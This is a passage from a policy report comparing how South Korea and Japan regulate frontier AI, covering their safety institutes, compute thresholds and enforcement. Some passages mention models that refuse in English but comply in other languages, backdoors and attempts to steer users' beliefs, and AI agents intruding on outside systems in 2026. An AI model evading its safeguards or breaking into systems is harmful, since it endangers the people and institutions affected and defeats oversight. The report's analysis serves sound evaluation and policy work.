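| Require tests by an outside body | Not possible |
| Inspect the developer's offices or seize documents | Not possible |
| Order a correction, suspension or recall | Not possible |
| Impose a fine | Not possible |

Publicity is probably the strongest tool on the list. Article 16 allows the government to give information to companies and "other people", and officials could argue that customers need to know which model is involved. A company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries might fix the model within days to avoid being named. But the Act doesn't expressly allow the government to name companies, which makes doing so riskier. The company could object that officials were punishing it for declining voluntary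 guidance, or had disclosed trade secrets. A developer that had few Japanese customers or had already published its model's weights would have little to fear from being named, even if the Act expressly allowed it.

If the company still refused, the government would have to use means outside Article 16. It could write a stricter guideline, stop buying the company's products or ask American officials for help. It could also respond to the committees' request for effective measures against such companies by proposing a new law, but that would come too late to help the hospital supplier. In South Korea, if the model was above the compute threshold, the minister could order the company to correct its breach of Article 32, a power no Japanese minister has.

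Existing laws apply most clearly to the criminals. The Penal Code covers the ransomware, as it did the AI-written virus the Study Group cited, and a separate law prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The difficulty is finding the attackers, who may well be abroad.

The government would rely on its cybersecurity laws to respond to the attack itself. A Cabinet Secretariat official told Kishi that, under the strategy based on the Basic Act on Cybersecurity, the government gathers information from victims and others, then issues warnings to stop the damage from spreading. The active cyber defence law, which the Diet passed in the same month as the AI Act, goes further by allowing police and the Self-Defense Forces to disable servers behind serious attacks. These measures deal with the attackers' computers, so the chatbot would stay on sale.

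Prosecuting the developer would be difficult. The nearest precedent concerns Winny, a file-sharing program whose author was tried for helping its users infringe copyright. Japan's Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in 2011. It held that someone who distributes software with both lawful and unlawful uses is an accomplice only if he knows of and accepts either a specific, imminent crime or a high probability that more than an exceptional few users will use the software to commit a crime. A general warning from a researcher is not knowledge of a specific crime, so it would not meet the first test. The AI company would probably not meet the second either, because almost nobody uses a chatbot to write ransomware.

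The hospital supplier could instead sue for negligence under the Civil Code. Japan's Product Liability Act does not require victims to prove negligence, but it covers only movable goods and so excludes software supplied online. The ignored warning would be the supplier's best evidence. The supplier would also have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to a stranger who had never used the chatbot, and that the attack would have failed without the model's help. A guideline under Article 13 might matter in such a case, because a court could consider what the government had told developers to do when deciding how careful the developer should have been.

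## The national AI safety institutes and their legal footing

In the power-station and ransomware examples, officials had no test results of their own to compare with the developer's. An AI safety institute (AISI), a public body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI, could provide them. South Korea and Japan each have one, but only South Korea's has its own article in the country's AI law. Neither the AI Basic Act nor the AI Promotion Act lets an institute demand access to a model, which limits the importance of this difference.

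### Founding and host bodies

Prime Minister Kishida Fumio ordered the creation of a Japanese AI safety institute in December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley summit. It opened on 14 February 2024. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, takes this speed as a sign of interest in international standards, and argues that Japan has cared more about making its AI rules compatible with other countries' than about reducing risks at home. The institute's early work fits that reading. In April 2024 it published a term-by-term comparison of Japan's AI guidelines for businesses with the US government's framework for managing AI risk, according to *Global AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a study by South Korea's state-funded Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRI).

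The Japanese institute's secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which also certifies the security of IT products. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee the IPA. Twelve ministries and agencies, including the defence ministry and the police, take part in the institute's work, along with five public technical bodies, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

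South Korea announced its plan for a safety institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where fourteen companies voluntarily pledged, among other things, to take account of safety institutes' feedback. SPRI wrote that September that the new body needed a clear role that would make AI safe to adopt without hampering private innovation. The institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory, in the same month that the science committee merged the AI bills. The South Korean and Japanese institutes therefore both started work before either country had passed an AI law.

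### What Article 12 lets the South Korean institute do

The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo (2025), in *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship*, reproduces the article in a set of slides. The science minister "may operate" an institute to work on AI safety, which the article defines as a state that protects people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and keeps a basis for trust in society. The institute's tasks are to:

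- define and analyse risks to AI safety;
- research AI safety policy;
- research criteria and methods for safety evaluation;
- research safety technology and standards;
- cooperate with other countries;
- support the work of making AI systems safe under Article 32.

Article 12 provides only that the minister "may" operate the institute, so a future minister could close it without breaking the Act. ITIF's summary that the article establishes the institute is therefore slightly too strong. The third task covers research into how to evaluate AI, but none of the six tasks expressly includes evaluating a company's model. The institute can presumably still do so as research or as support for Article 32, but Article 12 does not require the company to take part.

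The last task connects the institute to the duties on developers above the compute threshold, but "support" could mean helping developers assess their risks or helping the minister judge the results they submit. The minister receives the results and sets the methods, so the ministry decides whether the institute reads the reports or drafts the guidance. It would be awkward for the institute to help both developers and the minister, because it could help a developer design its tests and later advise the minister on whether those tests were good enough. Article 12 does not separate the two roles.

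Kim Myung-joo puts more weight on helping companies. His slides also call the institute the "AI Sherpa Institute" and connect its evaluations and guidelines to South Korea's aim of ranking among the world's top three AI powers. But he also lists dangers from AI, while the Act names none for large models. His list draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and includes loss of control, cyberattacks and information about weapons of mass destruction. The institute's own "risk map" classifies each risk by its cause (one category is AI acting autonomously), the stage at which it arises, and the ministry that should respond. If the science ministry built Kim's list into its guidance on Article 32, a developer could no longer satisfy the article with a report on biased answers alone.

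The four civil-society groups had supported the institute proposed in Ahn Cheol-soo's and Jeong Jeom-sik's bills, although they did not want MSIT as the regulator. These positions were reasonably consistent, since a body of specialists could provide expertise whoever the regulator was. The Act provided for an institute but put it under the MSIT minister, whom the groups distrusted. The minister also has the job of promoting the companies whose models the institute might test.

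### Japan's institute outside the AI Promotion Act

No article of the Japanese Act sets up the institute or gives it tasks. The institute works as part of the IPA, and a liaison council of ministries, run by the Cabinet Office, sets its general policy. The government can therefore change the institute's work without the Diet's approval. In December 2025 the governing LDP asked for the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of the institute and to help fund it with a stable grant. However, the Cabinet Office (内閣府), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, noted that joint supervision would need a change in the law, presumably the one that governs the IPA.

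In AISI Japan's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), staff describe the institute as a "virtual organisation" whose members have different rules for handling information and whose layers of governance make it hard to react quickly. This would be a serious handicap in frontier testing, because a developer is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without knowing exactly who will be able to see it.

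The Basic Plans, rather than the Act, give the institute its role. In the first, adopted on 23 December 2025, the Cabinet promised to roughly double the institute's staff immediately and called for technical evaluation of AI models. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026) goes further, calling for the "proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI" to deter threats to national security and for the institute to assess how good models are at cyber tasks.

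The second plan also directs the government to create a mechanism for feeding evaluation results into guidelines and ministries' work, so in July 2026 the institute's findings still had no fixed route into the Article 13 guidelines. The institute did have an older route into the AI Guidelines for Business, because it and the economy ministry run the secretariat of the expert group that updates them. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to support Article 16 inquiries with technical help on deepfakes, intellectual property, false information, and discrimination in education and hiring. The draft separately lists chemical and biological weapons as subjects for future model evaluations.

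### Japan's staff and budget

The Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at the Japanese institute in April 2026, some of whom also had jobs at the IPA or the research institute RIKEN. It put the British institute's staff at more than 200, including about 90 specialists. The Japanese institute received 380 million yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget included 8.8 billion yen to strengthen it, about 23 times as much but less than half of Britain's initial funding of roughly 20 billion yen. Part of the new money is for the safety of robots that work alongside people and for checking Japanese-language output. The money also funds a study of how to evaluate frontier models before release, a step towards a dedicated test facility.

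The staffing targets for AISI Japan differ. The LDP asked for 60 people as a first step. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae told ministers to aim for 200, on a par with Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets targets of 60 for fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but no date for 200. Even 60 may be hard to reach, since the institute says AI specialists are scarce and civil-service pay deters them. The LDP wanted the institute to be able to pay more. Ministries were also looking for 13 officials to second, three of them for AI security and defence matters.

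By July 2026 the institute had replaced its six teams with three groups, one each for planning, evaluation research and safety verification. Judging only by the organisation chart, this looks like a move towards testing.

### Guides, tools and joint tests

So far the Japanese institute has mainly published material that helps companies test their own AI systems. It has a guide to what a safety evaluation should cover and another on red-teaming. The March 2025 edition of the red-teaming guide includes detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype AI system. These help teach the method but contain no findings about a frontier model. In September 2025 the institute released a free evaluation tool with test data, and about ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements.

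Cabinet Office officials wrote that the institute lacked the people and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and had ended up producing only guides for companies. Contractors including NEC had built the free tool, and a data set for checking Japanese-language models had come from the National Institute of Informatics. The institute had also not checked models for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer users' beliefs, or backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves). The economy ministry (経済産業省), in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), also blamed thin staffing and funding for gaps in the institute's safety and security work. Both ministries were arguing for more money, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses, but they were also criticising a body that the government itself had set up and underfunded.

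Japan's most relevant tests have been joint ones. Both institutes belong to an international network of ten members, which Britain now coordinates. According to the Cabinet Office, Japan leads the network's work on joint testing. The second joint exercise examined how to evaluate models across languages. This matters to both countries because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean or Japanese. The network published a summary in February 2025 and a detailed report in June, and the report on a third exercise followed in July. The purpose was to improve evaluation methods, however, and better methods do not by themselves show whether a particular model is safe to release. When the network met in India in February 2026, its members were still setting out where they agreed on evaluation, such as the need to be clear about its purpose, and which questions remained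 open.

Kim Myung-joo's slides describe how the South Korean institute's evaluations are meant to work. Testers use prepared data to test a model or system separately for each risk, and then experts and automated tools combine the results into a safety report. The institute recommends improvements to the company, publishes some reports and keeps others confidential, and uses non-disclosure agreements. Kim's example of work with foreign partners is a "capture the flag" test, a standard computer security exercise in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. The test measures how well a model solves such problems and how dangerous its ability to exploit real flaws might be. The slides don't include any scores.

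Keeping the reports confidential is a reasonable condition of access, since publishing how a model breaks into systems would also help attackers. But outsiders then cannot tell whether a company acted on the advice.

### Access before release

Britain's institute has privileged access to leading models, and the American one has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, they agreed to share information about evaluations, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where AI is heading. The summary does not mention access before release, though the Cabinet Office hopes to test for possible misuse of new products from companies that sign such memoranda. The LDP wants developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier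 models before launch. Developers would need a reason to use it, such as expertise in Japanese or cybersecurity that the British and American institutes can't offer.

| Question | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2024 | February 2024 |
| Host body | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Legal basis | Article 12: the minister "may operate" it | No article in the AI Promotion Act |
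| Link to safety rules | Supports safety work under Article 32 | Helps run the business guidelines; planned support for Article 16 inquiries |
| Access before release | Depends on the developer's agreement | Depends on the developer's agreement |
| Power to compel a developer | None in Article 12; the minister can investigate under Article 40 | None, and ministries have none under the Act either |

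### The proposal to test models after release

ITIF would give South Korea's institute a larger role. It wants the National Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate AI systems after companies deploy them. The institute would test models in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and incidents, and publish its findings. ITIF also wants the Assembly to drop compute from Article 32, arguing that compute does not reliably predict risk.

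The testing half of this proposal is a good idea. It would give the ministry evidence that does not come from the developer, which the ministry lacks under the present Act. It is also practical, because testers can buy access to a released model like any other customer and start without the developer's permission. Publishing the results would put pressure on a company, which the Act's small fines do not.

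It is much weaker as a replacement for the compute rule. Testing in high-impact sectors would find a hospital system that misreads scans, but could miss a general chatbot that helps someone write malware at home. It would also start too late for a model with published weights, or for one that causes harm before release, as in the Hugging Face incident. The Assembly could keep the threshold and add testing by the institute as a check on what developers report, much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

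### Checking a foreign developer's claims

If an American developer says that its new model refuses requests in Korean and Japanese to write ransomware, either institute could check this after release by sending the model many such requests. Japan's free tool automates tests of this kind. A failure would disprove the claim, but a clean result would be weaker evidence because attackers keep looking for new ways around a model's refusals.

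To check a developer's claim that its model couldn't carry out a serious cyberattack even without its safeguards, the institutes need specialists, a realistic network to attack, and a version of the model with the safeguards turned off, which only the developer can provide. According to the Cabinet Office, Japan had no dedicated facility for this kind of testing in April 2026. South Korea's institute has worked on a suitable kind of test, but it would also need the developer's help.

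Neither institute can check claims about training compute or the security of the weights by testing a model, because the evidence is in the company's own records. In South Korea, the minister could investigate under Article 40 and pass what he obtained to the institute, but only if the ministry already suspected a breach and the foreign company cooperated. In Japan, the government could only ask the company for its records.

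## South Korea's compute threshold from decree to enforcement, 2025 to 2026

Article 32 could not apply to anyone until a presidential decree set the amount of training compute that would trigger it. In January 2025 MSIT set up a task force of about 80 experts to write the decree and the more detailed rules beneath it, according to Park. The AI safety institute was assigned to write the guideline on frontier safety.

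In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science committee, and 13 other lawmakers proposed a bill to delay the Act's enforcement by three years. The committee did not back it, and in July MSIT denied reports that it had decided on a delay.

### From the first draft to the final decree

MSIT showed its first draft of the decree to the presidential AI committee on 8 September 2025 and opened a revised draft for formal comment from 12 November to 22 December. According to DLA Piper, the government promulgated the final decree on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act took effect. The compute threshold stayed the same from the first draft to the final decree, but the rules around it changed.

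| Version | What triggers Article 32 | Enforcement in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 draft | 10^26 FLOP, plus risk criteria in a separate ministerial notice | Investigations and corrective orders, but no fines |
| November 2025 draft | 10^26 FLOP, plus criteria based on the state of technology and the level of risk | No fines; other details undecided |
| January 2026 decree | 10^26 FLOP and two further conditions, all required | No investigations or fines, except in grave cases |

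The Ministry of Science and ICT cited regulatory trends abroad and advances in AI as its reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26. *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ministry's press release for the November draft, cites an American standard of 10^26, California's law on frontier AI, and the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, an article on a September ministry briefing, links the number to an American national security memorandum.

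Neither precedent was in force when the first draft came out. President Trump had revoked the executive order with the 10^26 threshold more than seven months earlier, and California's governor signed the state's law three weeks later. MSIT's press release contains no estimate of how many models either threshold would cover, and no argument that the danger begins at 10^26 rather than 10^25. The ministry seems to have picked the more lenient of two well-known thresholds.

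Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister who presented the November draft, had asked for a minimal set of standards at the Assembly's 2024 hearing, when he was head of LG AI Research.

Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, summed up the divided reaction as "effectively unregulated" against "detrimental to competitiveness". *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the high threshold as one of several ways MSIT limited the law to as few companies as possible. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade body, listed transparency, the scope of high-impact AI, impact assessments and procedure among its serious concerns, but not the frontier safety duty, probably because so few companies would have to comply with it.

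### The three conditions

Under Article 24 of the final decree, an AI system falls under the safety duties only if it meets all of these conditions:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- its level of risk could have broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

Andrews notes that the usual name for such systems, "high-performance AI", comes from the drafting of the decree, not from the Act. She adds that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and is then subject to two sets of duties. Park points out that the conditions apply to all kinds of AI systems, while California's law covers only general-purpose models. A very large protein-design model could therefore qualify in South Korea.

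The second condition, that a model uses the most advanced technology, depends on what other companies are doing. If a model meets all three conditions in March and its developer releases a better one in October, a lawyer could argue that the older model no longer meets the second condition, even though thousands of businesses still run it. The sensible reading would apply the test on the day of release, since a model doesn't become safer when a successor appears.

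The third condition is circular. Article 32 requires developers to identify and assess risks, but only once a system's risk looks serious, so a developer that has tested very little can say it knows of no such risk. The word "could" helps because a regulator doesn't have to show that harm is likely, but someone still has to judge the risk before the duty to investigate begins.

In the EU, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. South Korea's extra conditions can only remove systems from the list, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the South Korean threshold, stays outside Article 32 however dangerous it turns out to be. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, an early summary by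 the law firm Baker Botts, describes the September drafts as applying to systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", but the final decree contains no such alternative.

It is also unclear who decides that a system qualifies. Article 33 lets companies ask the minister to confirm whether a system is high-impact, but that procedure is separate from the compute threshold. Under the September draft of the safety notice, which was still not final in August 2026, a developer would file its first results within three months of "confirmation" and new results every year. It would also report a material change or new risk within a month and a serious incident within seven days. The seven-day rule would add incident reporting, which the Act itself lacks. But the three-month period would never start if nobody confirmed that the system qualified.

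### How to estimate training compute

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token reflects how a language model learns. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

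Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the South Korean threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer would have no duties under Article 32.

That calculation is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold.

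An estimate can also start from the hardware. Prabhakar and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time to train V3 on Nvidia's H800, which is rated at about 990 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, a plausible figure, the total is again about 3.3 × 10^24. This method is more useful for outsiders, who may know the size of a company's data centre but not how much text the company used for training. MSIT's draft guideline accepted three approaches: theoretical estimates like the formula, empirical or statistical estimates, and hardware logs, which would normally be the most reliable but are available only to the developer.

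The threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, but English versions of the rule often misstate it as a rate. The ministry's translated press release and the IAPP article both give it as 10^26 operations "per second". A computer that fast would need about 100 billion H800 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 of these chips would reach the total in about 29 days, which would cost about 140 million dollars at two dollars per chip-hour.

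### Later training stages and distilled models

Developers used to do nearly all of a model's training in one main run. They now do a larger share afterwards, using chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens what worked. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025 that this later training could produce strong reasoning. The shift weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting only the main run's compute, because they assumed later stages used about 1% as much.

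Article 32 refers to the "cumulative" compute used for learning, a word that naturally covers every stage of training. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold. California's law expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the South Korean article has no such definition. MSIT published a final safety guideline in January 2026, but its guidelines do not bind the courts, so a developer near the threshold could still contest the count.

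A related problem arises when one company fine-tunes another's published model. Suppose a start-up adds 10^22 FLOP of training to a model that already took 1.2 × 10^26. The system's cumulative compute is above the threshold, although the start-up contributed less than a hundredth of 1% of it. The ministry applies the Article 32 duty only to developers, but the start-up has arguably developed something too. It would be more reasonable to hold the start-up responsible for the risks its own changes create.

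Distillation creates a bigger gap. It means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", so the student gains some of the teacher's abilities with relatively little compute. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with 1 trillion parameters generated a trillion of those tokens, that would add about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is still less than a tenth of the threshold.

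The student model would meet the compute condition only if the count included the teacher's own training, and Article 32 is hard to read that way. The teacher's training did not adjust the student's parameters. Counting it would also mean that anyone who trained a small model on a large chatbot's answers might have to include the chatbot's training compute in their total. A power to designate individual models below the threshold, as in the EU, would be more practical.

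### Why officials counted no models

After MSIT officials briefed reporters in Seoul on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, The Korea Herald reported that the government believed no AI model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria for Article 32. This is hard to reconcile with the published estimates. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of xAI's Grok 3 at about 4.6 × 10^26. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is also well above the threshold, and Park cites another estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4.

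The second and third conditions could explain part of the discrepancy. By January 2026 xAI had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, so officials could have said that the older model no longer used the most advanced technology. But they could hardly have said this about every large model in the world, because some model must be the most advanced. They would also have had to conclude, under the risk condition, that none of these systems could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. If they did, they do not appear to have published their reasoning.

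The extra conditions also do not explain the ministry's earlier reported position. According to Asia Business Daily, which gave only the 10^26 figure as the standard, no model at home or abroad met it in September 2025, though the government expected some to do so soon. The newspaper may have simplified the briefing. If it did not, officials believed that no developer had reached a figure that Epoch AI thought at least two had already passed.

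A better explanation is that neither OpenAI nor xAI had published the training compute of these models, so Epoch AI had to infer it. An official with no confirmed number might rather say that no model qualified than accuse a foreign company based on an estimate. However, the estimates would need to be about four to five times too high for all three models to fall below the threshold. An error that large is plausible for one model but less so for all three.

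Excluding later training stages wouldn't solve the problem either, unless those stages made up most of each total. Most likely, officials counted only models with confirmed figures, found none, and had no pressing reason to look further. They had promised not to investigate anyone for a year, and Article 32 doesn't require developers to announce that they have crossed the threshold. This is a guess about the officials' motives, but it requires fewer coincidences than the alternatives.

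A count of zero has become harder to defend since then. If the largest training runs kept growing about fourfold a year, the biggest in mid-2026 would have used around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times the threshold. No company appears to have been publicly identified as subject to Article 32. In November 2026, ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*, a comparison of frontier AI laws around the world, set out the three conditions as current law but did not name a system that met them. The omission is weak evidence because the article does not investigate enforcement. A developer might also have filed results with the minister confidentially.

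### The "world first" claim

Officials described Article 32 as the first legislation anywhere to impose safety duties on frontier AI. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, played this down at the January briefing: "This is not about boasting that we are the first in the world".

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, including the extra ones for systemic risk, had applied since August 2025, as Prabhakar and colleagues record. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before South Korea's. The Korea Herald contrasts South Korea's technical threshold with an EU system based on how companies use AI. This fairly describes the EU's high-risk rules but omits its rules for general-purpose models, which also have a compute threshold.

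South Korea may still have been the first country to adopt such duties in a national statute of its own, since the EU and California are not countries. This is a technicality, because EU rules apply directly in 27 countries. South Korea was not ahead in enforcement either. The Commission could not fine providers of these models under the EU Act until August 2026, and South Korea's fines were on hold until at least January 2027.

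Park claims instead that South Korea was the first to put a general AI law fully into effect. This is closer to the truth, because the EU has introduced its Act in stages. But the notice on how to comply with Article 32 was still unfinished seven months later, so "fully" somewhat overstates the status of the frontier rules.

### Compute as a measure of risk

ITIF calls the compute threshold "deeply problematic". It objects mainly that compute measures the resources used in training, not what happens when people use the model. It cites Stanford researchers who found that compute does not reliably predict a model's real-world abilities or risks. It also argues that different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold set for language models could miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems.

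ITIF also argues that faster chips and better algorithms make thresholds outdated. This is true of better algorithms, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Faster chips let more companies afford to cross the 10^26-operation threshold, but they don't change what a model trained with that amount of compute can do.

Park objects that the threshold leaves out the compute a model uses after training. He cites Snell and colleagues (2025), who found that giving a model more computation while it works on a problem can improve its reasoning more than making the model larger. Article 32 counts only compute for learning, so a model that works on a problem for an hour has the same total as one that answers at once. The total is also the same whether a company runs one copy or a thousand. A training threshold therefore cannot measure the number of agents or how they work together, both of which contributed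 to the danger in the Hugging Face incident.

Heim and Koessler give the usual reply, that compute is only a first filter. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the threshold covers some harmless models, because later evaluation will clear them. This answers ITIF's complaint about harmless systems fairly well, especially at a threshold as high as 10^26. It does not answer the complaint about dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter does not select those models for later evaluation.

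South Korea's decree resembles the filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, in that it applies a compute threshold first and a judgement about risk second. But they wanted an evaluation to decide which safety measures a developer must take, whereas the decree's second stage decides whether the developer has any duties at all, and requires no evaluation beforehand. The ministry has added a way to excuse harmless large models but has not dealt with the larger problem, which is that dangerous small models aren't covered.

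Compute is still worth keeping as the threshold measure because the alternatives are slower or easier to manipulate. A threshold based on user numbers would miss a model that a developer has not released. One based on test results would depend on tests that developers run themselves and can make easy. The better reform would require developers to notify the minister of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and let the minister add smaller models when tests show a serious danger. Park also wants the ministry to reconsider the threshold and clarify its guideline, whose obligations he considers broad and ambiguous.

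### The grace period

MSIT promised companies more leniency as the Act's start date approached. In September 2025 officials said they would not impose fines for at least a year but could still investigate and order corrections. By January 2026 they had also ruled out investigations during that period, except in cases involving deaths, human rights abuses or similarly grave matters. They told reporters they might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

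This difference matters a great deal for Article 32, because the ministry issues an order after an investigation. Under the September plan, it could have ordered a developer to fix a dangerous model but would not have fined the developer for disobeying. Since January, it has ruled out such orders except in grave cases. The duty has been binding since 22 January 2026, so a developer that ignores it is still breaking the law.

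After the grace period ends, the decree also lets the ministry decline to investigate if it already has enough evidence, or if it thinks a complainant wants personal gain or means to obstruct officials' work. The second ground could be a problem for frontier AI, since the people most likely to know about a hidden danger are rivals and unhappy employees, who often have mixed motives. The ministry would do better to check whether a complaint is true before considering the complainant's motives.

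Concern for start-ups was the main public reason for leniency. The ministry opened a support desk to help companies work out whether the law applied to them, and it planned to help pay for certification and impact assessments. Kim Kyeong-man acknowledged that smaller companies had their own worries, but these are mostly about labelling and high-impact AI, because few start-ups can spend 140 million dollars on one training run. Small firms' lack of readiness is therefore a reasonable argument for delaying most of the Act but a poor one for delaying Article 32, because the companies it is likely to cover are among the richest in the world.

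### The amendments of December 2025

The Assembly passed amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect, and the government promulgated them on 20 January 2026. Some applied from 22 January, and the rest from 21 July, together with a revised decree. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes changes that reorganised the presidential AI committee, supported skilled workers and encouraged public bodies to buy AI.

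The amendments also recognised "AI-vulnerable groups", people who have difficulty using AI and whose views the government must take into account. In its draft decree of May 2026, MSIT included job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region, reasoning that they have less access to expensive, high-performance AI.

None of this changed the frontier rules. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) list of article headings for the amended Act shows new articles on research institutes and on help with the cost of AI products, but the heading of Article 32 is the same. Park's text of Article 32, cited from the amended Act, contains the same duties as before.

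A larger revision is under way. In its national action plan, the presidential AI committee, of which Park is a member, said the Act's regulatory provisions lacked clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with rules abroad. The committee had considered postponing the Act but settled for amending it later. It told MSIT to protect people affected by AI as well as users, to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and businesses that use AI, to clarify how far developers are responsible for later uses, and to improve the transparency rules. MSIT has set up a task force to work on these changes. None of the four changes concerns the compute threshold or catastrophic risk, although the third could change a frontier developer's obligations for products that others build on its model.

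### After the agent incidents of 2026

The committee drew up that list before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems. Other governments responded with new rules. According to ZDNet Korea, OpenAI told the Australian government in September that an AI agent had intruded on a government website. Australia judged the information it received insufficient and by mid-November had announced plans for a law that would require independent evaluation and incident reports and create a new regulator. New York had begun registering companies under its frontier law, which from 2027 will require them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

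We know of no comparable South Korean proposal to change Article 32. ZDNet Korea describes Article 32 as South Korea's existing answer to the same problem and mentions no plan to strengthen it. Legislators may have filed bills that received little coverage, as happened fairly often in 2024.

The government could do much without the Assembly. MSIT could finish the safety notice and keep the seven-day deadline for incident reports. The Cabinet could amend the decree to remove the risk condition, or to presume that a system above 10^26 FLOP meets it unless the developer shows otherwise. The ministry could also announce that a break-in by an AI agent counts as a grave case, which would let it investigate during the grace period even if nobody had died. Regulating models below the threshold would be harder, because Article 32 covers only systems at or above an amount of compute set by decree.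 The government could lower that amount for all systems, but it would need an amendment to the Act to cover a single dangerous model.

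## How Japan has applied its Act to advanced AI, June 2025 to late 2026

In the eighteen months after the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, Japan's government adopted two national AI plans and a set of guidelines, studied two uses of AI, and pressed one foreign company to change its product. In November 2026 a government working group proposed adding binding duties for advanced AI and penalties to enforce them, both of which the Act had left out.

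### The two Basic Plans

Japan's Cabinet adopted its first plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025), on 23 December 2025. The plan is mostly about Japan's slow adoption of AI and weak investment in it. A short passage on risk covers errors, discrimination, crime, disinformation and threats to national security, and the only national security threat it names is cyberattacks. The plan has no separate term for the most capable models.

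The Cabinet expected to revise the plan about once a year but replaced it in less than seven months, on 14 July 2026. Jiji Press's *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* mentions the launch of Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, as part of the background. The second plan centres on agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal by planning, acting, checking the results and revising their approach.

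| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | No separate term | "Highly capable frontier AI", both as a danger and as a tool for defence |
| Severe misuse | Cyberattacks and fraud | Adds terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons |
| Autonomous agents | A new business tool; officials are to study trade between agents | Autonomous cyberattacks, chains of malfunctions, unclear responsibility |
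| Safety evaluation | Technical evaluation of models by a larger safety institute | Proactive evaluation of frontier AI, traceability, and information sharing in a crisis |
| Article 16 inquiries | Deepfakes are the example | To run "in a more agile manner" |
| The AI Promotion Act | No promise to review it | Proactive and continuous review |

The July version's new term for frontier models, "highly capable frontier AI", may just be a better translation of the same Japanese words. In the same passage on cyber defence, the English version of the June draft, Japan's Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), has "high-performance AI".

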